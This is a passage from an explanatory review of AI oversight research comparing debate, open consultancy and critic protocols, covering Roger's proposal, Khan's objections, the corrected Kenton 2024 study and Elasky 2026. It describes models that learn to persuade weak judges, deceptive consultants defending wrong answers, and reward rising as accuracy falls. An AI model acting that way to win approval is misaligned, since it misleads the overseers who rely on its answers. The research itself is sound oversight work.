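The last toy model concerns a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Suppose a mathematical statement can be settled only by a long computation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater assigned an answer would reach the opponent's answer half the time if it computed in front of the judge, so training would discourage it from doing so. A consultant free to choose its answer can compute first and then defend the result. Roger calls this variant CoT-before open consultancy, and suggests that the judge might even reward reasoning that doesn't obviously lead to either answer, as a sign of good faith.

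The advantage is greatest when the judge sees everything the model writes. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), both players had a chain of thought that neither the judge nor the other player could read. An assigned debater can do the computation privately in that chain of thought, then argue for its side whatever the result. But it can't show the judge an honest computation that contradicts its assigned answer. An open consultant can defend the answer its computation reaches, so it keeps part of the advantage even when models can think privately.

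### What the judge has to ignore

The training loop works only while the judge's probability depends on the argument. If developers trained the judge alongside an open consultant, the judge could end up believing the consultant completely. Then c and w would both be close to 1, and c − w would be too small to train on. Roger's solution is for the judge to score each case as if the consultant's side were assigned at random rather than chosen by the model.

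To train a judge to do this, developers would need similar questions with known answers. One model would learn to justify randomly chosen sides, while the judge learned to say whether the side was correct. Roger's proposal therefore still uses assigned consultancy to train the judge. The judge never defers to the model during training, but afterwards the overseer defers completely by taking the model's pick as the final answer.

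### Two combinations with debate

Roger sketches two ways to combine the methods. In distilled debate, an expert model predicts which side would win a debate on the question, and its prediction is the final answer. Nobody runs the actual debate. Even if a noisy judge would pick the true side only 56% of the time, a good predictor names the true side every time. The prediction also accounts for rebuttals, because each side could attack the other in the predicted debate. Irving and colleagues had already allowed for something similar in 2018. After training, their agents could state their answers without debating, since each would have chosen its answer with a debate in mind. The drawbacks of distilled debate are that people have no exchange to read and that the benefit of reasoning before choosing is lost.

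The other hybrid adds a consultant to the debate. Developers train a consultant that reasons before picking its answer, and the judge sees its transcript together with the arguments of two ordinary debaters, who may dispute it. A person or a weaker model still makes the final decision, which makes the outcome easier to examine, and the judge can benefit from honest computation. But the judge's verdict again introduces noise. Roger also expects the debaters' arguments about the transcript to be less truth-seeking than ordinary debate arguments.

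### A close relative of ordinary training

Open consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, which usually relies on a reward model trained to imitate people's ratings of answers. When an answer needs a justification, a high score from the reward model is close to a judgment that the output is convincing. Roger lists two main differences. First, reward models usually also score qualities other than how convincing an answer is. Second, developers train them partly on questions with known answers, so a reward model may have memorized which answer is right.

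If open consultancy is nearly the same as the feedback developers already use, debate needs to beat it to justify the added complexity. But if ordinary feedback fails once people can no longer judge the answers, open consultancy may fail too. The case for open consultancy again depends on whether c stays above w when the judge doesn't already know the answer.

In the school-mathematics trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, one protocol, a stand-in for human feedback, has the judge read a single argument and give a probability. This is nearly identical to Roger's training step. Truth had almost exactly the same advantage under this protocol as when the judge read no arguments. The judge evidently preferred the right answer on its own, and the argument did not change this preference on average. Among the handful of consultant models tested, truth's advantage under this protocol was larger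 for the more persuasive ones, as Roger would hope. When the judge could question the consultant, there was no significant trend.

They also object to using open consultancy as a baseline, arguing that its results are heavily biased by the behaviour of current models, which may not carry over to superhuman ones. This criticism is fair for experiments that only prompt a model to choose, since those measure how honest the model already is. It applies less to Roger's version, in which training is supposed to determine the choice.

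### Roger's forecasts

Roger thought there was a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions used in the science-fiction experiments, if developers trained the consultant by reinforcement learning and used no tricks that would make the judge's verdicts easier to fit. He thought there was a 50% chance that the reason-first variant would beat both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, if the judge was less capable or had fewer resources than the consultant.

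Roger's main evidence came from the same consultancies in which Khan and colleagues had seen judge accuracy fall as consultants became more persuasive. He noted that consultants defending right answers were still much more convincing after all the selection, and an open consultant's choice depends on which answer is more convincing, not on the size of the gap. He also expected truth's advantage to grow if measured in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection, which he considers the natural scale for rewarding a model. As two acceptance rates approach 100%, the gap between them in percentage points has to shrink. If they go from 90% and 80% to 99% and 95%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, while in log odds it doubles from 0.8 to 1.7. But changing the scale can't change which answer is more convincing on a given question, so it strengthens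 the incentive to choose that answer without making the answer more likely to be right.

Roger attributed most of assigned consultancy's poor results to noise in the judge's verdicts, which open consultancy should handle well. He also expected models of that generation to be bad at predicting, without training, when a wrong answer would be easier to argue. An experiment with opinion questions offers some support for this expectation. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded four models' opinions on 145 moral dilemmas and contested issues, keeping only questions the models answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge whose character conflicted with its opinion and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often abandoned their own opinion for the one they expected the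 judge to hold. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched.

The description was a decoy, and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to stay objective. Consultants won more often when they argued for what they believed, whether they had chosen that side or been assigned it. The models had guessed wrongly about what would persuade the judge, and training on its real verdicts would have pushed them back towards their own opinions. Roger predicts this effect, but the consultants may have won more often simply because the judge shared their opinions. It tended to choose the same side of a given question whoever was arguing, in 77.7% of consultancy verdicts on average. These questions also have no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show that true answers are more persuasive, only that sincere consultants persuaded this judge more often.

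Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to convince and lets it choose its side, to find out whether it eventually learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. He thought it would be even better to add a tiny reward for bad answers, to check that if the consultant stayed honest, it did so because training favoured honesty and not by luck. At least one training result since then has been discouraging. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a lone model to convince a weaker judge on mathematics problems, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from an early peak.

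### Khan's objection: convincingness depends on the protocol

Khan, who had commented on a draft, disputed the idea that an argument stays equally convincing from one procedure to another. In a debate, the judge reads both cases in one transcript, so its probabilities for the two answers have to add up to 1. In two separate consultancies, the judge hears only one case at a time, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. In Khan's example, the judge might give 0.9 to the square root of 3 being irrational after one consultancy and 0.9 to its being rational after the other.

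Suppose the false argument offers 17,320,508 divided by 10,000,000 as the square root of 3. The number is a ratio of whole numbers, and an ordinary calculator may well seem to confirm it. With a single consultant, c and w are equal, so a hostile model loses nothing by choosing the lie. In a debate, an opponent would point out that the number's square is about 2.99999997, not 3, and the true side would win easily. Khan attributes most of debate's benefit to this comparison between arguments. Roger's noisy-judge model leaves it out by assuming that putting two justifications side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is.

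Khan also thought the disagreement arose partly because researchers in two fields had different problems in mind. AI control studies how to use models safely even if the models are trying to subvert their overseers. Khan described the difficulty there as scheming and a limited budget for audits, and he agreed that open consultancy is a better baseline for that work. In scalable oversight, the difficulty is a gap in expertise, so the judge may be unable to spot a flaw until someone else points it out.

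An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check, helps to separate these cases. Irving and colleagues compare a single model rewarded by a judge to NP, the class of questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Suppose the question is whether a delivery round can be completed in under 100 kilometres. If such a route exists, a consultant who says "yes" can present it, and the judge can add up the distances. A sensible judge would give close to 1 to a "yes" with a valid route, close to 0 to a "yes" without one, and something in between to a "no". The consultant then scores higher by telling the truth whether or not a route exists, so Roger's condition holds without an opponent.

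Other questions have no such certificate. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best move in a position of the board game Go. A novice can't assess a move suggested by an expert program, and a fluent explanation might support a bad move as well as a good one. But if a second copy of the program plays the strongest reply, and the two play on to the end, the novice can count the score. Khan's objection is strongest for questions like this, because a lone consultant has no reason to supply the replies that would show its answer is bad. Open consultancy is most plausible for questions like the delivery round.

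Roger accepted much of this. He agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate in practice for very smart models, especially if reasoning before choosing didn't help them much, because interaction between arguments is often important. He thought it was unclear when this would start to matter and for which tasks, and saw that as a question for experiments. He conceded that the post might have overstated how much open consultancy outperforms assigned consultancy, but still held that overseers should be able to identify the kinds of questions on which the judge's opinion is uninformative. Similar questions with known answers could help them do this, but not help them spot a single exception within a kind.

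### The open-debate reply

The debate researcher who defended random assignment raised a different objection, that Roger had compared a consultant trained to choose its answer with debaters who can't choose theirs. In a working system, the reward for winning debates would also train the part of the model that chooses an answer. A debater would learn to choose the answer most likely to win and argue it against the next most likely. The judge could also see each answer's predicted chance of winning.

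Let d be the probability that the right answer wins a debate. A debater that picks the right answer with probability q wins with probability qd + (1 − q)(1 − d), which rises with q whenever d is above one half. In Roger's noisy-judge model, d is 56%, so assigned debate would be right 56% of the time. But a trained debater whose own pick is the final answer would choose the right answer every time, as the open consultant does. The result is the same with the Spanish-speaking judge, since a d of 51% is enough. In both toy models, the advantage Roger found comes from letting a trained model choose, not from removing the opponent.

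Roger replied that he hadn't really considered what happens when debate supplies the reward, and he agreed that debate then brings the benefits of open consultancy. Since the model can choose its answer under both methods, debate does better if the number of questions on which the right answer wins more than half its debates is larger than the number on which it is more convincing by itself. Khan's square root example shows how this could happen. Open consultancy could do better if the judge is easily distracted by irrelevant points, which is the only situation in which Roger thinks even assigned consultancy can beat debate.

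Open consultancy is simpler than debate, which is still a practical reason to use it as the baseline. Roger advises debate researchers to check that their protocol improves on open consultancy before adding a second model. Elasky and colleagues followed this advice and made open consultancy their main comparison. They call it a "cleaner baseline" because it leaves out the critic without forcing the model to defend an answer it would reject.

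The two researchers didn't fully settle the question of reasoning. The debate researcher pointed out that a debater can also reason before it picks an answer, and sample many chains of thought to see which answers they support. Roger agreed that this is often a good way to build the case for the right answer, but it may be a terrible way to build the case for the wrong one, since honest reasoning seldom leads there. The opposing debater would have to construct a justification after the fact, and the judge would then be weighing a real computation against advocacy, much as in the hybrid where the consultant's transcript serves as evidence. Roger suspected that on some tasks the computation would count for so much more than the advocacy that it would be odd to call the result a debate.

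## What happened to judge accuracy when models first chose their answers

Kenton and colleagues first compared open consultancy and open debate directly in a 2024 study at Google DeepMind. When the strong model defended the answer it would have given anyway, weak judges who heard only that model were about as accurate as the model itself, and more accurate than judges of a debate. But the debate judges were much better at noticing when the strong model was wrong. Both results depend on how the team simulated the model's choice, and the first appeared only after a question from Roger led the team to find a bug in its code.

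### Nine tasks and four judges

The team took 128 questions from each of nine collections and reduced each question to two possible answers. Three of the tasks were extractive. One used the science-fiction stories from the earlier experiments, another used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third used GPQA's graduate-level science questions, with an expert's explanation of the right answer as the hidden text.

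Four of the five closed tasks were GPQA again, without the explanation, exam questions from many subjects, questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods, and formal logic puzzles. The fifth was school arithmetic, in which the two options were short computer programs and only one gave the right result. The ninth task used college-level questions about images, which both sides could see.

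Gemini 1.5 Pro was always the consultant or debater in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions. All four models are now several generations old.

Consultants and debaters could each write up to 150 words a turn for three rounds, so a debate judge could read up to 900 words of argument and a consultancy judge only 450. Michael et al. and Khan et al. had avoided this difference by allowing consultants twice as many words. It probably didn't matter much here, because cutting both protocols from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

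### Results with assigned answers

Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all three types of task. The evidence is weakest for the image questions, where the main text says consultancy was significantly worse than debate but an appendix says the difference wasn't significant.

Debate did less well when compared with a judge answering alone. On extractive tasks, it helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four were more accurate still when they could read the text. On closed tasks, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro wasn't significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both less accurate after a debate than on their own. The team gives most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma 7B may be too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They also suspect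 that ordinary fine-tuning gives models plenty of practice at answering questions but little at judging arguments.

Even in the extractive result, the arguments may have helped judges less than they appear to have. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiment on the same stories, judges did better with verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. An overseer of a superhuman system may not have a tool that can verify evidence in this way.

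### How the study simulated a choice

For open consultancy, the team kept only the runs whose assigned answer matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answer. The model gave that direct answer after reading the text on extractive tasks and after seeing only the question on closed tasks.

The consultant in a kept run had therefore been instructed, like any assigned consultant, to put winning ahead of complete honesty and not to concede to the other side. It was defending an assigned answer that happened to match its opinion. A consultant free to choose its answer might have argued differently, for example by admitting doubt on a question it found hard.

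The team gave judges the same instructions as in assigned consultancy, telling them that the consultant might be arguing for the right or the wrong answer but not how often it was right. Judges didn't know that the open consultant had chosen its answer, so that can't have made them trust it more. Their verdicts in the kept runs are the same ones the team had already counted under assigned consultancy, so any difference in accuracy comes from which runs the team kept.

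For open debate, the team just labelled one debater as the protagonist, which doesn't change the verdict. Open debate therefore has the same accuracy as assigned debate, apart from a tiny difference in how the team handled invalid replies from the judge. Comparing the two open protocols means comparing consultancy, where the consultant now defends the right answer most of the time, with the same debates as before.

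### The bug in the filter

Kenton and colleagues put the first version of the paper online on 5 July 2024 and posted a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, three days later. Roger read the summary and was surprised that, on closed tasks, judges in open consultancy seemed to do no better than they did alone. Judges weaker than the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could have scored higher by believing whatever it told them. Roger suggested that the judges were suspicious, which was reasonable because they couldn't know that the consultant was sincere, and that their suspicion had cancelled most of the benefit of its help.

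After Roger's comment, the team checked its code and found a different cause. The filter was supposed to keep the consultancies that matched the strong model's direct answer, but it had used the judge's direct answer instead. Suppose GPT-3.5 is the judge and would answer A, which is wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro would answer B. The filter should have kept the consultancy for B but kept the one for A, so GPT-3.5 was given an argument for its own wrong answer. Over many questions, such a judge will score about as well as it does alone, which is the pattern Roger had noticed.

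The error was probably harder to notice on extractive tasks, because the faulty filter used the answers that judge models gave after reading the text, and even weak models answered fairly well this way. The error had no effect when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, because the judge and the consultant were the same model. The image results were therefore unaffected.

With the bug fixed, weak judges in open consultancy were roughly as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly, and more accurate than judges in open debate. Debate protagonists won slightly more often than before, but judge accuracy in debate stayed the same. A member of the team conceded to Roger that open debate doing worse was a somewhat bad sign. The team replaced the charts in the forum post on 11 July and the paper on 12 July.

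The July text still describes judge accuracy in the two open protocols as roughly equal on closed and image tasks. The NeurIPS version, published later that year, limits this claim to the strongest judge and adds that weaker judges did worse in debate than in consultancy. It also gives the base rates, which readers need to interpret the accuracy figures. The conference version is therefore the better source for the open protocols, although Kenton and colleagues did not update the findings in its introduction and conclusion to reflect the correction.

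### Accuracy after the correction

Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions. A judge who always accepted the model's answer would score exactly these percentages. When weak judges in open consultancy reach roughly the same accuracy, they have benefited from a better-informed model, but there is no sign that their judging improved on its answers.

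Judges' poor results when the consultant was mistaken are less of a failure if the purpose is to find out what the model believes. Roger told the team that these results didn't surprise him at all, because he sees open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its errors. His own proposal takes the consultant's answer as final. The team replied that they needed the judge's verdicts because they were interested in the feedback a consultant would receive in training.

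A judge can match the consultant's accuracy without believing everything the consultant says. On the extractive tasks, a judge that rejected 4% of the consultant's right answers and 29% of its wrong ones would still score 88%, the same as a judge that always deferred. Telling these two judges apart requires splitting the results by whether the consultant was right, which the team did.

### When the model chose the wrong answer

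In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their accuracy was high in the first case and low in the second. In open debate, judges were also more accurate when the protagonist was right, but the gap was much smaller. They rejected many more of the protagonist's wrong answers than consultancy judges did, but they also rejected some of its right ones.

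Kenton and colleagues consider catching wrong answers perhaps the most important thing for a weak judge to do. They say that, compared with consultancy judges, debate judges do slightly worse when the strong model is right and much better when it is wrong. Consultancy is still more accurate overall because the model is right much more often than it is wrong. The last column of the table shows how large a loss on right answers would cancel the gain in a hypothetical case where debate judges catch 40 percentage points more of the wrong answers.

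| Task type | Questions | Model's own answer right | Approximate number it got wrong | Loss on right answers that cancels a 40-point gain on wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 384 | 88% | 46 | 5.5 points |
| Closed | 640 | 84% | 102 | 7.6 points |
| Images | 128 | 71% | 37 | 16.3 points |

On extractive tasks, a small loss of accuracy when the model chose the right answer is enough to make debate less accurate overall than consultancy, and consultancy was more accurate on those tasks. On the image task, the two protocols were about equally accurate overall, so for every 10 points debate gained when the model chose the wrong answer, it must have lost about 4 points when the model chose the right one. "Slightly worse" fairly describes that loss only if the gain was also modest.

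The table also provides little evidence about wrong answers. With 46 questions, the 95% margin of error on the share of wrong answers that judges catch can be as large as 14 points, and with 37 it can reach 16. The direction of the difference between debate and consultancy is more certain than its size. The closed tasks supply more errors, but these come from five different collections. If most of them come from a hard collection such as GPQA, comparing the model's right and wrong choices partly compares easy subjects with hard ones.

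The introduction includes a stronger claim, that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether or not the consultant had chosen the right answer. This fits the corrected accuracy only if judges accepted almost everything. A judge that accepted 90% of both right and wrong answers would score only 80% on the extractive tasks, 8 points below the consultant. The results section describes judge accuracy as high when the consultant chose the right answer and low when it chose the wrong one. This description is safer because it allows for a judge that catches a minority of the errors.

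When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged closed questions, the consultant's choice was, by construction, the answer Gemini gives when it works alone, so the judge was in effect deciding whether to keep its own answer. Debate evidently led it to correct some mistakes, since it judged more accurately in debate than in consultancy when the chosen answer was wrong. But its overall accuracy was lower after debate than alone, so debate must also have led it to abandon a larger number of right answers. For instance, if debate had corrected 30% of its mistakes, it would have gained about 5 points of accuracy, and it would have had to abandon more than 6% of its right answers to end up worse off.

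### Why the model's own mistakes are harder to catch

The team also compared open consultancy with the full set of assigned consultancies. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges were about equally accurate in both. When it argued for the wrong one, they were less accurate in open consultancy, which means they found it harder to catch falsehoods the model would have chosen than those the experimenters assigned to it.

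The first half of this result was close to inevitable on the extractive tasks, because the open consultancies for right answers are the same transcripts as 88% of the assigned ones. If judges accepted 90% of these shared runs, their acceptance rate across all the assigned runs would have to be between 79% and 91%, however they judged the rest.

Only 12% of the assigned consultancies for wrong extractive answers involve a mistake that Gemini 1.5 Pro made itself. In the other 88%, it argued for an answer it would have rejected. The rate at which judges catch wrong answers in assigned consultancy therefore mainly measures how well they see through such arguments, and it overestimates how often they would catch the model's own mistakes.

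Kenton and colleagues suggest that question difficulty explains the result. The questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is likely to struggle with them too, whereas assigned answers are chosen without regard to difficulty. On a closed task, the judge may also share the misconception that misled the consultant. The same reasoning applies to debate, where judges were less accurate on the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong.

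Sincerity could also contribute. The models had been through training that encourages honesty, which the team thinks may make them worse at arguing for the dishonest side. A consultant defending its own mistake doesn't have this problem, because it believes what it is saying. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with opinion questions, consultants won more often when they argued for their own view, which fits this explanation. On closed tasks, the judges' unaided answers could help separate the effect of sincerity from that of question difficulty, because sincerity can't affect a judge that sees no argument. If unaided judges did just as badly on the questions the consultant got wrong, difficulty would be enough to explain the result.

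Which explanation is right affects how far the result carries over to other models. A model without the honesty training might lie as fluently as it tells the truth, which would make the false answers it was assigned to defend harder to catch, even if the questions were no more difficult. The team suggests repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

### What the split says about rewards

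Based on the split by correctness, the team concludes that training on a weak judge's verdicts is less likely to amplify wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy. Consultants and protagonists would both be rewarded when the judge accepts their wrong answers, but this would happen less often for protagonists. The inference is reasonable given the verdicts, but the filtered consultancies don't show what reward the consultant would have received for defending the other answer to the same question, which matters for training.

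Training favours a wrong answer only if defending it gets more reward than defending the right one would. When the consultant chose the wrong answer, the reward for the right one is recorded only in the discarded run, where the same consultant defended it to the same judge. Comparing the kept and discarded runs on each question would directly test Roger's bet that the true answer is usually more convincing, at least for consultants without training in persuasion.

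A single debate gives more of this information, because a judge that rejects the wrong answer has accepted the right one. Kenton and colleagues also measured how much defending the right answer helps a debater. They paired five debaters in 512 one-round debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, and gave each debater an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. Four of the debaters were the models from the main study, and the fifth was a second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that wrote four drafts and submitted the most persuasive. On the team's scale, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 61% of the time.

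Every debater had a higher rating when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. A trained protagonist would therefore get more reward on average by choosing the right answer, although the wrong answer could still win on some questions. On extractive tasks, the advantage grew slightly with the debaters' skill. On closed tasks it showed no clear trend, so Khan and colleagues' more optimistic finding from the story questions doesn't seem to hold there. Similarly, judge accuracy rose with stronger debaters mainly when the judge depended on them for text it couldn't see.

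One reason for the weaker results on closed tasks may be that the judge did not always recognise a flaw when a debater pointed it out. The team read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on questions about popular falsehoods. In 11 of the logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Six of the questions about popular falsehoods were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

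All of these results come from prompted models that weren't trained on the verdicts, and none of the judges were human. The antagonist also had to disagree with the other debater. In 88% of the extractive debates, it therefore argued against the right answer, which may partly explain why debate judges rejected some correct answers that consultancy judges accepted. As a fairer comparison, Kenton and colleagues proposed letting both debaters choose their answers, even if they chose the same one. They thought this might raise judge accuracy further, but they didn't test it.

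## Whether an opponent helps when the first model picks its own answer

The antagonist in the 2024 open debates had to oppose the protagonist even if it agreed with the answer. The judge could learn nothing from the fact that it objected, because it objected to right answers as well as wrong ones, so only the content of its arguments could help. Elasky and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2026. Their critic reads the proposer's answer, decides whether it agrees, and argues for that decision. Compared with open consultancy, adding this critic made the judge's verdicts much better in three of five pairings of models and made no detectable difference in the other two.

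### What a free critic tells the judge

When a critic is free to agree, its stance is evidence about whether the answer is right, even before it gives reasons. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro played both proposer and critic on a set of grid puzzles, and 62.5% of the proposed answers were right. The published error rates imply that an answer was right 88% of the time when the critic agreed with it and wrong 97% of the time when the critic disagreed. A judge starts with about 0.95 bits of uncertainty about such an answer, and the critic's stance removes about half a bit, whereas the stance of a critic required to disagree removes none.

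A critic's agreement is especially useful to a judge that rejects too many right answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a puzzle and an answer from the stronger Opus 4.6, it rejected about a third of the right answers. When it also read the critic's opening statement, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. A critic required to disagree would have argued against all of those right answers.

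The critic also had little reason to object to an answer it thought was right. On programming problems, the instructions called the exchange a collaborative review, in which both models could win if the answer was right and the critic said so. A critic that disagreed with an answer the judge accepted would lose. Whether critics concede depends on their incentives, since the critics that Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained to beat the proposer rarely conceded by the end, even when instructed to confirm right answers.

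A free critic that is a copy of the proposer is likely to share its mistakes. The Opus 4.6 critic endorsed about half of the wrong answers it saw, and the Gemini critic about a fifth. When the critic endorsed a wrong answer to a puzzle, it had usually accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the examples. A forced critic would at least have looked for a flaw each time. Elasky and colleagues didn't test one, so their results show what a free critic adds to open consultancy but not whether it is better than a forced critic.

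### Five pairings on code and grid puzzles

The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is right only if every cell is correct.

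Both tasks are closed, so the judge saw the same problem as the stronger model. The proposer wrote an answer, and the researchers reused it across protocols wherever they could so that differences between verdicts would come from what the judge read next. In open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer over two rounds. In debate, the proposer and critic spoke in each round without seeing the other's argument for that round, and the critic couldn't change its stance. The judge then ruled the answer right or wrong.

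The researchers scored these rulings by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, so that judges wouldn't score well just by agreeing with the proposer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater, by judge | Gain from debate over open consultancy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
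| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The study would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points in the last two pairings, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three pairings that gained, debate judges accepted a wrong answer 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than consultancy judges. These figures are shares of all questions, including those the proposer got right. As a share of wrong answers alone, acceptance fell much further, from roughly 70% to 47% with the Opus pair, from 49% to 22% with the Gemini pair and from 61% to 33% with the larger Qwen pair.

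These judges improved without rejecting more right answers. In the 2024 open debates, judges caught more mistakes but also rejected more right answers, and the weaker judges became less accurate overall. Here overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points. The difference could be due to the free critic, which objected to a right answer on at most 3.5% of questions in these three pairings. But the tasks and models also changed. Between 26% and 40% of the proposers' answers were wrong, compared with 12% on the extractive tasks in 2024, so catching mistakes raised overall accuracy more.

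On the puzzles, judges who saw only the answer rejected a correct one on 10.8% of questions with the Gemini pair and 21.0% with the Opus pair. Adding a lone consultant's explanation cut these figures to 0.8% and 2.5%, evidently by helping the judge recognise a correct rule. But the explanation also made incorrect rules more believable, and judges accepted wrong answers more often, up from 13.3% to 18.3% of questions with Gemini and from 16.0% to 27.7% with Opus. Debate kept almost all of the reduction in wrongly rejected answers and reversed much or all of the increase in wrongly accepted ones.

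### A better critic and a judge that checks

The pairings that gained differed from those that didn't in how well the critic classified answers as right or wrong, compared with a judge who saw the answer alone. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, yet two of the pairings gained nothing, so that ability alone does not explain the gains. The researchers conclude that the critic has to classify answers better than the judge does, and that the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

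The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict and record whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program or testing a rule on the examples. The table gives the share of these verdicts in which the judge had done so. The critic's lead is calculated from the published scores and error rates.

| Debater and judge | Critic's lead over judge alone, in macro-F1 points | Checked: answer only | Checked: consultancy | Checked: answer and one critique | Checked: full debate |
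|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +12 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +16 | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +19 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −6 | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +1 | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

One programming problem shows how the judge could check a critic's claim. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

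The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic named that case. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

It isn't clear that both conditions are necessary. Both hold in three pairings and neither holds in the other two, so no pairing tests a careful judge with a poor critic or a careless judge with a good one. The gpt-oss judge may have been right not to rely on its critic, which was a worse classifier than the judge. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the critic's lead from that of general ability.

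Using the critic's lead to predict the benefit is also partly circular. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic's stance would get the same score as the critic, so its gain over judging alone would equal the critic's lead by definition. The scores therefore can't rule out that judges had switched from deferring to the proposer to deferring to the critic. Reviews of the judges' reasoning suggest they had not, but a single model produced those reviews, and no human had checked a sample of them.

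### One critique did as well as a full debate

In the successful pairings, judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. But with the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without improving the judge's score. For labelling answers, a single critique is better value. With the Opus models, it cost an estimated $0.76 per puzzle once the answer existed, compared with $1.55 for a full debate and $1.48 for consultancy.

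Rebuttals may matter more when a procedure favours answers that the judge rates highly. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the oversight team at Arcadia Alignment generated 50 answers to each question and favoured those the judge rated highest. Letting a critic respond before the judge rated them generally made the favoured answers more accurate. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and an older set of grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and they measured the accuracy of the favoured answers, not of the judge's verdicts, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

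Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate helped only because it used a second speaker. They ran this test on the programming problems but not the puzzles, giving the judge two independent consultants that each defended their own answer. Compared with one consultant, the score rose by 2.1 points with the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller pair. Adding a second consultant didn't substitute for a critic on these problems.

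### Stronger judges and simpler prompts

How much the critic helps depends heavily on how well the judge does without it. The researchers kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and changed only the judge. In some runs they replaced it with the 122B model that had written the arguments. In others they removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own tests.

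| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1, open consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9, not significant |

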